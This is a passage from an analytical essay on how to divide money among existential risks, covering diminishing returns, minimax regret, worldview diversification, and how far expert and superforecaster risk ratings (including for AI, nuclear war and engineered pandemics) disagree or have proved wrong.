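None of these curves comes from measuring work on existential risk. The nearest large body of data concerns medical research. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes an analysis of American institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the National Institutes of Health, which found that institutions with more funding tended to have lower scientific productivity. This is evidence of diminishing returns in a large, mature field, while some risks have only a handful of specialists.

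Money can also create new opportunities. In 2016 Karnofsky expected that, over the next decade or so, tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best work on a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. More capable AI had made safety experiments more practical, so researchers could use more money. The letter also describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's first class had five fellows, and it now runs several classes a year with around 100 in each.

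The example fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that returns are unusually high early in a field, although a funder that picks its success stories will make early grants look good. For a neglected risk, the first few grants may achieve more than the logarithmic formula suggests.

### Why a small donor and a government may differ

A donor should also account for what others spend. If a risk already receives *c* dollars from others, the next dollar does *r*/*c* of good, so the donor should start with the risk where *r*/*c* is highest.

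Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $300 million on reducing AI risk, $200 million on engineered pandemics and $1 million on nuclear war. With Ord's ratings and logarithmic returns, the next dollar does three times as much good on preventing nuclear war as on AI risk, and six times as much as on pandemics. A donor with $1 million should give it all to preventing nuclear war. A donor with $100 million should give about $3 million to that and $97 million to AI risk, because after the first $2 million, the next dollar would do no more good on nuclear war than on AI risk.

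*Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* similarly advises small donors to fund whatever they think the largest funders have neglected most, even if they would not give that cause the largest share of everyone's money. Karnofsky did not recommend that people giving $100 or even $100,000 a year spread their donations across causes as his organisation did.

A small share of a budget can also be too little money to be useful. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues able to give informed feedback. Nuclear war's share of a $10 million budget, $74,000, would not pay for that. The same 0.7 percent of a government's $10 billion budget would be $74 million, enough for a substantial programme. A government therefore has more reason than a small foundation to keep some effort on every risk.

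### Hedging when nobody trusts the probabilities

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. If they win a prize for drawing a red ball, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. They also choose the first urn when the prize is for a black ball, although the second urn cannot have fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black balls at the same time. These people might judge each option by the worst odds they find plausible.

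That caution can favour splitting a response between options. Charles Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone who isn't treated effectively. One of two drugs works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same drug, everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each drug to half the population, exactly half survive. The split is better in the worst case, although Manski thinks people could reasonably argue for either policy.

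The same caution can favour spending the whole budget on one risk. In the earlier example, spending it all on risk A averts 100 units of harm, while spending it all on B averts 400 if B is severe and 1 if it is minor. Suppose the foundation believes the chance that B is severe is between 1 and 30 percent and uses the lower figure. Spending on B then averts about 5 units on average, so the whole budget goes to A. Splitting protects people from x-pox because if one drug fails, the other must work. Here, spending on A averts 100 units whether or not B is severe, so the foundation does not need to split its budget to get a safe result.

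Minimax regret is a different cautious rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret here means the shortfall from the best result that was available. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the foundation spends a share *x* of its budget on B, its regret is

- 300 × (1 − *x*) units if B is severe, because each dollar left on A should have gone to B
- 99 × *x* units if B is minor, because each dollar spent on B should have gone to A.

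The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 300/399, or 75 percent. The foundation then falls short by at most 74 units, compared with 300 if it put everything on A and 99 if it put everything on B. Manski gives the general formula. If the known option achieves *W* and the uncertain one achieves between *L* and *U*, the uncertain one's share is

(*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*)

The formula doesn't include probability, so B gets 75 percent of the budget whether its chance of being severe is one in four or one in a million. Anyone who follows expected value will find that excessive when the chance is low. At a 10 percent chance, the split averts an average of 56 units, while spending everything on A would avert 100. At one in a million, the split averts 26, so the foundation would give up about three-quarters of the good it could do to guard against the possibility that B is severe,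 which it almost certainly isn't.

The result also depends heavily on the best case for B, which may be the least reliable number. If someone persuades the foundation that spending on a severe B could avert 4,000 units instead of 400, B's share rises to 97.5 percent. This is close to Pascal's mugging, except that the promised benefit doesn't have to sound probable.

Minimax regret is a poor basis for keeping some effort on every serious risk, because its allocations can swing sharply as more risks are added. Suppose there is a second risk exactly like B, and that either, both or neither could be severe. Minimax regret then gives half the budget to each of those two risks and nothing to A. With five or more risks like B, it gives everything to A, because splitting the budget among the others would do too little for any one that turned out to be severe.

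Manski's main defence is that people often have no believable probability to use. Research may establish only lower and upper limits on what a policy can achieve, and any precise probability then rests on an assumption that nobody can support. Like Claxton, he objects to keeping the old policy until strong evidence favours the new one. *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) shows that minimax regret leads to a split in a large class of problems, and he restated the case in a 2025 book chapter.

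He also defends splitting because it produces evidence. In one example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the existing curriculum, while a new programme could lead to anything from 0 to 4. The formula puts 32.5 percent of pupils in the new programme. As results arrive each year, the range narrows and the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. But a foundation trying to prevent a rare catastrophe seldom sees results like these, so the initial 75 percent might stay in place for decades.

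In a more moderate version, the foundation could accept a range of probabilities and apply the same formula to the average harm averted at each end of the range. If it is confident that the chance of a severe B is between 1 and 10 percent, spending on B averts at most 41 units on average, and the whole budget goes to A. If the chance could be from 1 to 50 percent, B gets 51 percent of the budget. B gets money only if the range extends above about 25 percent, the probability at which the two options have the same expected value. This version seems much easier to defend, but it gives no money to a risk that everyone agrees is probably minor.

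### Splitting money between outlooks

Open Philanthropy adopted "worldview diversification" in response to a different sort of uncertainty. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about values, facts and methods that favours one kind of giving. One worldview might favour evidence-backed health charities, another farm animal welfare and another the prevention of global catastrophes. His policy was to put substantial money behind each worldview he found highly plausible.

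He began with the case against it. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. His own organisation roughly estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns would seem 10,000 times better to someone who valued the two equally, 100 times better to someone who valued a human year 100 times more, and worthless to someone who gave hens no weight. The two uses of money are unlikely to be about equally good, so one could argue for funding only the one more likely to be better. A foundation also has less reason than an investor to hedge, because it does not go bankrupt if its grants do no good.

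Karnofsky's reply rests partly on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any worldview only doubles the good done. If a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good under each of the lesser worldviews, it achieves 5 under the best. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview then achieves 10 units, while an equal split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. The split is better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh this argument, but he thought the actual differences were smaller, after allowing for how badly his reasoning might be mistaken.

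Such mistakes strengthen the case for splitting. Karnofsky imagined that one of the ten is really worth 1,000 units, but nobody knows which. An equal split always includes it and gains 1,000 units. Putting all the money on one worldview has a one in ten chance of gaining 2,000, or 200 on average. This advantage also comes entirely from diminishing returns, because both policies would gain 1,000 on average if ten times the money did ten times the good.

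He had another argument for cases where people's values differ too much for them to agree on a common measure of good. If they made an agreement before knowing who would be rich, they might decide that whoever ended up with far more money than the others should pay for some of everyone's priorities. Under Karnofsky's assumption about returns, the rich person's own cause would lose at most half of what it could have gained, and the others would gain a great deal.

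There were practical reasons too. Staff who already know several fields can expand work quickly if the organisation changes its mind, and they can advise donors with different values. A funder backing ten long shots is more likely to see at least one succeed, which helps it judge its own record.

Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts more weight on values. It lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money among them by how credible it finds each one, without converting them all to one measure. The statement concedes that this approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and rests on a controversial philosophical premise.

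This argument supports low-rated risks less than it first appears to. Ord's risks all fall under the same one of the four worldviews, so a funder could give global catastrophes a large share and spend all of it on AI. Disagreements about whether nuclear war or AI is the larger danger are usually about facts, and both dangers can be compared in the same units. Karnofsky's point about mistaken reasoning still applies to these disagreements, but the argument about incomparable values mostly does not.

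Coefficient Giving follows the same pattern. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and says it usually tries to make the last dollar do equal good "within and sometimes across cause areas". *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes that approach for its health and wellbeing grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. That year it also announced that it was urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity, which covers the two largest risks in Ord's table.

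Some critics accept splitting the money but dispute the shares. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds* argues that animal welfare gets far too little by the values of the typical person in effective altruism. Others object to how the money affects a small field. The encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving* reports a complaint that the funder has drawn much of biosecurity's experienced research staff towards a narrow part of the subject concerned with extremely unlikely events. If specialists are scarce, funding a low-rated risk can take people away from a higher-rated one even when the two budgets are separate.

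### When a society cannot afford to avert everything

A government that spent enough to avert several catastrophes would make its citizens noticeably poorer. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck work out how that should affect the choice of which ones to avert. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by *w*, the largest share of its consumption that society would permanently give up to remove the threat, and the cost by *t*, the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for averting it.

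The usual test is to avert a catastrophe if *w*, the share of consumption society would give up to avert it, is greater than *t*, the tax on consumption needed to do so. This works for a single catastrophe but can fail for several. Paying to avert the first leaves people with less to spend, so the tax for the second hurts more. The benefits also can't simply be added together, because a society willing to give up 40 percent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe would be less willing to give up another 40 percent to avert a second.

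Their rule first converts both figures into changes in welfare:

*G* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1 and *C* = (1 − *t*)^(1−η) − 1

Here η is a measure of risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists often use values from 2 to 5. Society should avert whichever set of catastrophes gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of their *G*s) / (the product of their (1 + *C*)s)

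Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". One of their examples has three catastrophes and η equal to 2. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. Each passes the usual test easily.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only, or third only | 1.28 |
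| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and one other | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

The best choice is to avert the second and third catastrophes and live with the first, even though the first is the one to avert if society can avert only one. A government that dealt with the first catastrophe before considering the others would do worse, and one that tried to avert all three would do worse still.

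This is an argument against highest-first, but it does not support putting a little effort into everything. Martin and Pindyck also consider reducing each threat partly. If cutting the second half of a risk costs about as much as cutting the first half, society should normally avert each catastrophe completely or leave it alone, with at most one partly averted. Every catastrophe should get some effort only if the first small reductions are almost free and the last ones are extremely expensive, which is another form of diminishing returns. If society is very risk-averse, it should avert exactly one catastrophe.

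They also applied the rule to rough figures for seven threats. With risk aversion (η) set at 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In their model, a climate catastrophe is unlikely in any given year but very damaging, and greater risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses. All seven threats pass the usual test in both cases, so the choice depends on a value judgement as well as on the ratings.

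The result matters less for foundations, because even $1 billion a year is only about a thousandth of 1 percent of world output, and the usual test works well at that scale. The test can still fail if society faces many modest projects. For example, if averting each threat costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, then with η at 2 society should avert 17 of them, however many there are.

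Extinction also changes how the risks affect each other. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the other catastrophes make people poorer without killing everyone, and this makes averting any one of them more valuable. But preventing a pandemic from ending humanity achieves less if AI ends it anyway. *When causes multiply* argues that focusing on the single best cause makes sense when the effects of different causes add up, but that the case for doing so changes when they multiply. Humanity survives only if it escapes every extinction risk, so its chances of escaping each one multiply. With Ord's figures, removing the 1 in 10 risk from AI would make removing the pandemic risk about 11 percent more valuable. That is a reason to work on both, but a tenfold error in either rating would matter far more.

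## How far wrong risk ratings have been

We can only check whether real risk ratings are off by a factor of ten if we have a record to compare them with, and few serious risks have one. Engineers can count reactor accidents, and physicists can measure a constant again with better equipment. There is no such record for human extinction, so the main evidence about extinction ratings is how much people's estimates differ.

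### Ratings that events have tested

In 1975 an American study led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. His team traced the chains of failures that could end in a meltdown and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so that rate would have produced 0.7 meltdowns on average. Instead there had been three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and five cores had melted, three of them at Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years or one melted core per 2,900, about four to seven times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 4 percent.

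The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. But a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study in 1978, before any of the three accidents. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the stated error ranges were much too narrow.

Physicists have made the same mistake with far better data. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones and found that the stated margins of error were consistently too small. The speed of light recommended in 1941, for example, was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792, so the error was four times the stated margin.

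The error of 16 kilometres per second is evidence that careful people misjudge their own margins of error, even for a quantity they can measure repeatedly. It is only about 0.005 percent of the speed of light, too small to be evidence that risk ratings are wrong by factors of ten. If the error in Ord's estimates were also four times the stated margin, measured on a log scale, his factor of 3 would become a factor of 81 (3⁴).

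### What 169 forecasters thought

The most thorough attempt to rate the risks that nobody can check is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions) made private forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

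Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' medians with Ord's figures. The experts' medians in the table come from specialists in each risk, except in the last row, which includes all kinds of experts. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. Ord's figures cover the period to 2120 and include more than extinction, so we would expect them to be somewhat higher.

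| Cause | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts, by 2100 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 17% |

When two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one of them is wrong by at least the square root of the factor between them. Both are wrong by exactly that much if the truth lies halfway between them on a log scale, and otherwise one is further off. Experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 on engineered pathogens, so at least one group was wrong by a factor of 10 or more. On AI they differed by a factor of 8, which guarantees an error of only about a factor of 3.

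The order of the risks also varies. Ord rates engineered pandemics 33 times as high as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate nuclear weapons 7 times as high as engineered pathogens. AI is first in all three columns, but a list compiled from several sources could put nuclear weapons above it, because the experts' figure for nuclear weapons is higher than the superforecasters' figure for AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that people who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others. If someone's figures are all too high or all too low, the error largely cancels out in their own ranking, but not in a list that combines different people's figures.

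Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the smallest probabilities. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100, 37 times by 2050 and 200 times by 2030. Their estimates for nuclear weapons differed by a factor of 2 for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity (8 percent against 4 percent), but by a factor of 7 for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of a war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

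Even the chance of a nuclear war was hard to estimate from history. Most forecasters counted no past nuclear catastrophes, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some then applied the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event to get a plausible upper limit on the yearly risk. For 77 years, that limit is about 4 percent. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in that period, and still others dismissed those as products of a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

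Estimates also varied widely around the median within each group. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 percent or more. If the answers follow a normal curve on a log scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 18. If Ord's figures for nuclear war and supervolcanoes each had errors with that standard deviation, there would be a 29 percent chance that the two risks are in the wrong order.

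The extremes were much further apart. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal plots the AI experts' answers for 2030, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Someone who means "practically impossible" might write almost any number of zeros, so some of this spread is probably carelessness about tiny numbers, and the quartiles are a better guide to serious disagreement.

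Despite all this, the two groups largely agreed on how to spend extra resources. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 extra researchers, both gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even if it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

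### Four months of argument

The organisers paid cash prizes for persuasive explanations and hoped that participants' estimates would converge. On AI risk, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38 percent, while the experts' fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

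Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, followed the debates as they happened. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he describes experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were partly seeking support for what they already believed and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when their forecasts could be checked.

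A longer attempt to narrow the disagreement did no better. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other well. Yet they expected the answer to the best single question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

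The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group put the risk of a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, at 40 percent over the next thousand years, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human abilities in most economically relevant work by 2100. So ratings of a risk for this century can differ more than a hundredfold largely because people disagree about timing.

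The tournament's experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. A different panel might have given a different median, but the size of any difference is unknown.

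### Checking the short-term forecasts

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and such rules predict both well.

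In forecasts from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

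Forecasters made the opposite mistake with carbon capture, expecting far too much. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The two medians were within a factor of two of each other, but both were at least 32 times too high. Agreement between forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and the gaps in the earlier table may well understate the errors.

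The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term ratings to trust, but it found that people who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. There is therefore little more basis for choosing between 0.38 percent and 3 percent than there was in 2022, although superforecasters who expected slow AI progress have some reason to reconsider.

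### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest shift on record came from changing how people gave their answers. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction from AI, close to the experts' figures. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5 percent for extinction within a hundred years.

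In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in "1 in X" for each risk. The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than before. By the square-root rule, at least one set of answers is wrong by a factor of nearly 800.

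The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its results don't show the effect of either change alone. Karger described a later test in which the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people moved to the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction, because people seldom use them for anything rarer than 1 in 100. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and gave a 15 percent chance that it would cause human extinction.

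Smaller differences between surveys matter as well. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of around 15 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 among American respondents, about seven times the institute's 2 percent, though the most common answer was about 1 percent. Nobody should set a budget by such polls, so it matters more whether experts' answers shift in the same way. An institute employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker could still change an expert's rating by a factor of several hundred.

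### How the errors arise

titotal lists eight sources of error, including anchoring (the pull of whatever number a person has just seen) and a lack of relevant data, even where data seems plentiful. For example, researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and attacks become rarer by a steady factor as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the trend bends down very slightly, the estimate falls a thousandfold. New weapons could just as easily make the estimate far too low.

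Guesses about probabilities also lack natural limits. Someone who doesn't know how many people live in Tanzania still knows the number is between ten thousand and a billion or so. Nothing similar stops a guess about the probability of bioterrorism from being wrong by ten orders of magnitude.

People make bad risk estimates worse by trying to be modest, since ignorance about an event is not a reason to think it fairly likely. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because he thinks it would sound arrogant to be 99 percent confident that it won't erupt. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

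Estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps can also be far off. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, and if his chance at each stage were 80 percent, the total would be 26 percent. Similarly, at Fukushima one tsunami disabled backup systems that were supposed to fail independently. Even when errors are independent, multiplying six estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 gives a result that is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5.

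Some biases depend on who is estimating. A film about a killer robot makes that disaster easier to imagine, being used to normal life makes any disaster harder to imagine, and researchers have an incentive to think their own subject is important. Estimates also spread between people. If a respected thinker guesses 5 percent, others may start from that figure, and one person's guess begins to look like a consensus. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

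From this, titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. That seems too strong for the whole list of risks, because the Yellowstone example works only if the scientific estimate is much better than the man's guess.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower claim that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superhuman AI. Astronomers can use a theory to work out how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small ones that do, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, but the tournament's written explanations contained much the same speculation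 as ordinary conversation.

A good track record would not do much to show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are accurate, they argue, because exaggerating those risks barely changes ordinary scores. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

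That result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1 percent were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose the habit. They still could not show that someone who is good at rating lightning strikes is also good at rating AI, so the objection about past events still applies.

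The best reply came from Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. He accepted that the forecasts were unreliable, but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the danger were negligible, and Englander fairly asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the danger were high.

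Unreliability weakens high and low ratings equally, so if nobody can justify a rating of 10 percent for AI, nobody can justify one in a million either. A funder who moves money from AI to pandemics because the AI rating is a guess is relying on another guess, and experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the pandemic rating.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons the public can examine, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This principle concerns legitimate power rather than probability. It has little bearing on a foundation choosing between two grants, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. Karger advises anyone using the numbers to try the decision with both 0.3 percent and 3 percent. The disagreement matters only if the choice changes, and in that case nobody should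 be very confident in the choice.

### How the size of the error varies

Estimates differ more when the event is less like anything that has happened. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* gives median estimates of 0.85 percent from experts and 1 percent from superforecasters for a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

| Event | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity | Experts and superforecasters | 1.2 times |
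| Nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity | Experts and superforecasters | 2 times |
| Reactor meltdown | 1975 estimate and the record to 2011 | 4–7 times |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Experts and superforecasters | 7 times |
| Extinction from AI | Experts and superforecasters | 8 times |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | Experts and superforecasters | 100 times |
| Extinction from AI | The public, in percentages and in odds | 600,000 times |

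Only the reactor row compares an estimate with what happened. The other rows measure disagreement, which can be small when everyone makes the same mistake. As a working assumption, it seems reasonable that estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 to 10 for disasters with a long record or a well-understood mechanism, and by a factor of 10 to 100 for extinction caused by technology not yet built or used. Ord's factor of 3 looks too small for the second group. Asteroids belong partly in each group, because astronomers can count them but can only guess at the aftermath of an impact.

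Better measurements are possible. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, has been leading an experiment that asks people for small probabilities with known answers, such as the chance of dying by lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* points to structured methods for questioning experts that conservation biologists use and risk researchers could adopt more widely.

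Forecasters can also rate smaller events that might come before a catastrophe. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median yearly chance of 0.3 percent for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Researchers can test models for such abilities long before anyone can check the epidemic forecast.

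The next large group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. A cheaper test could come sooner if the institute repeated its answer-format experiment with experts, which it had not done as of September 2024. Asking half of a panel for percentages and the other half for odds would show how much a rating like 3 percent depends on the answer format.

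## Whether correcting for error raises or lowers a low rating

Anyone who thinks a rating could be wrong by a factor of a hundred still needs a number to act on. Two well-known corrections both move a rating towards what is typical of its kind, and move it further when the rating is less reliable. One raises very low ratings, because the calculation behind them may contain a mistake. The other lowers the highest ratings, because overestimates tend to end up at the top of a list. A low rating therefore rises if it starts below what is typical of its kind and falls if it starts above.

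### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

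Almost all of that total comes from the second term. A reported risk of one in a trillion would give nearly the same total, and so would Salotti's 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level asteroid. Once the reported risk is small enough, the total depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely disaster is if it is wrong. With the same two guesses, a reported risk of 1 in 10,000 rises by only about 1 percent.

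Ord and his colleagues accept that a mistake can also make an estimate too high, but when the reported risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

"Probing the Improbable" divides mistakes into failures of theory, of the model and of calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones.

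They used retractions to estimate how common serious flaws are. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cited hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

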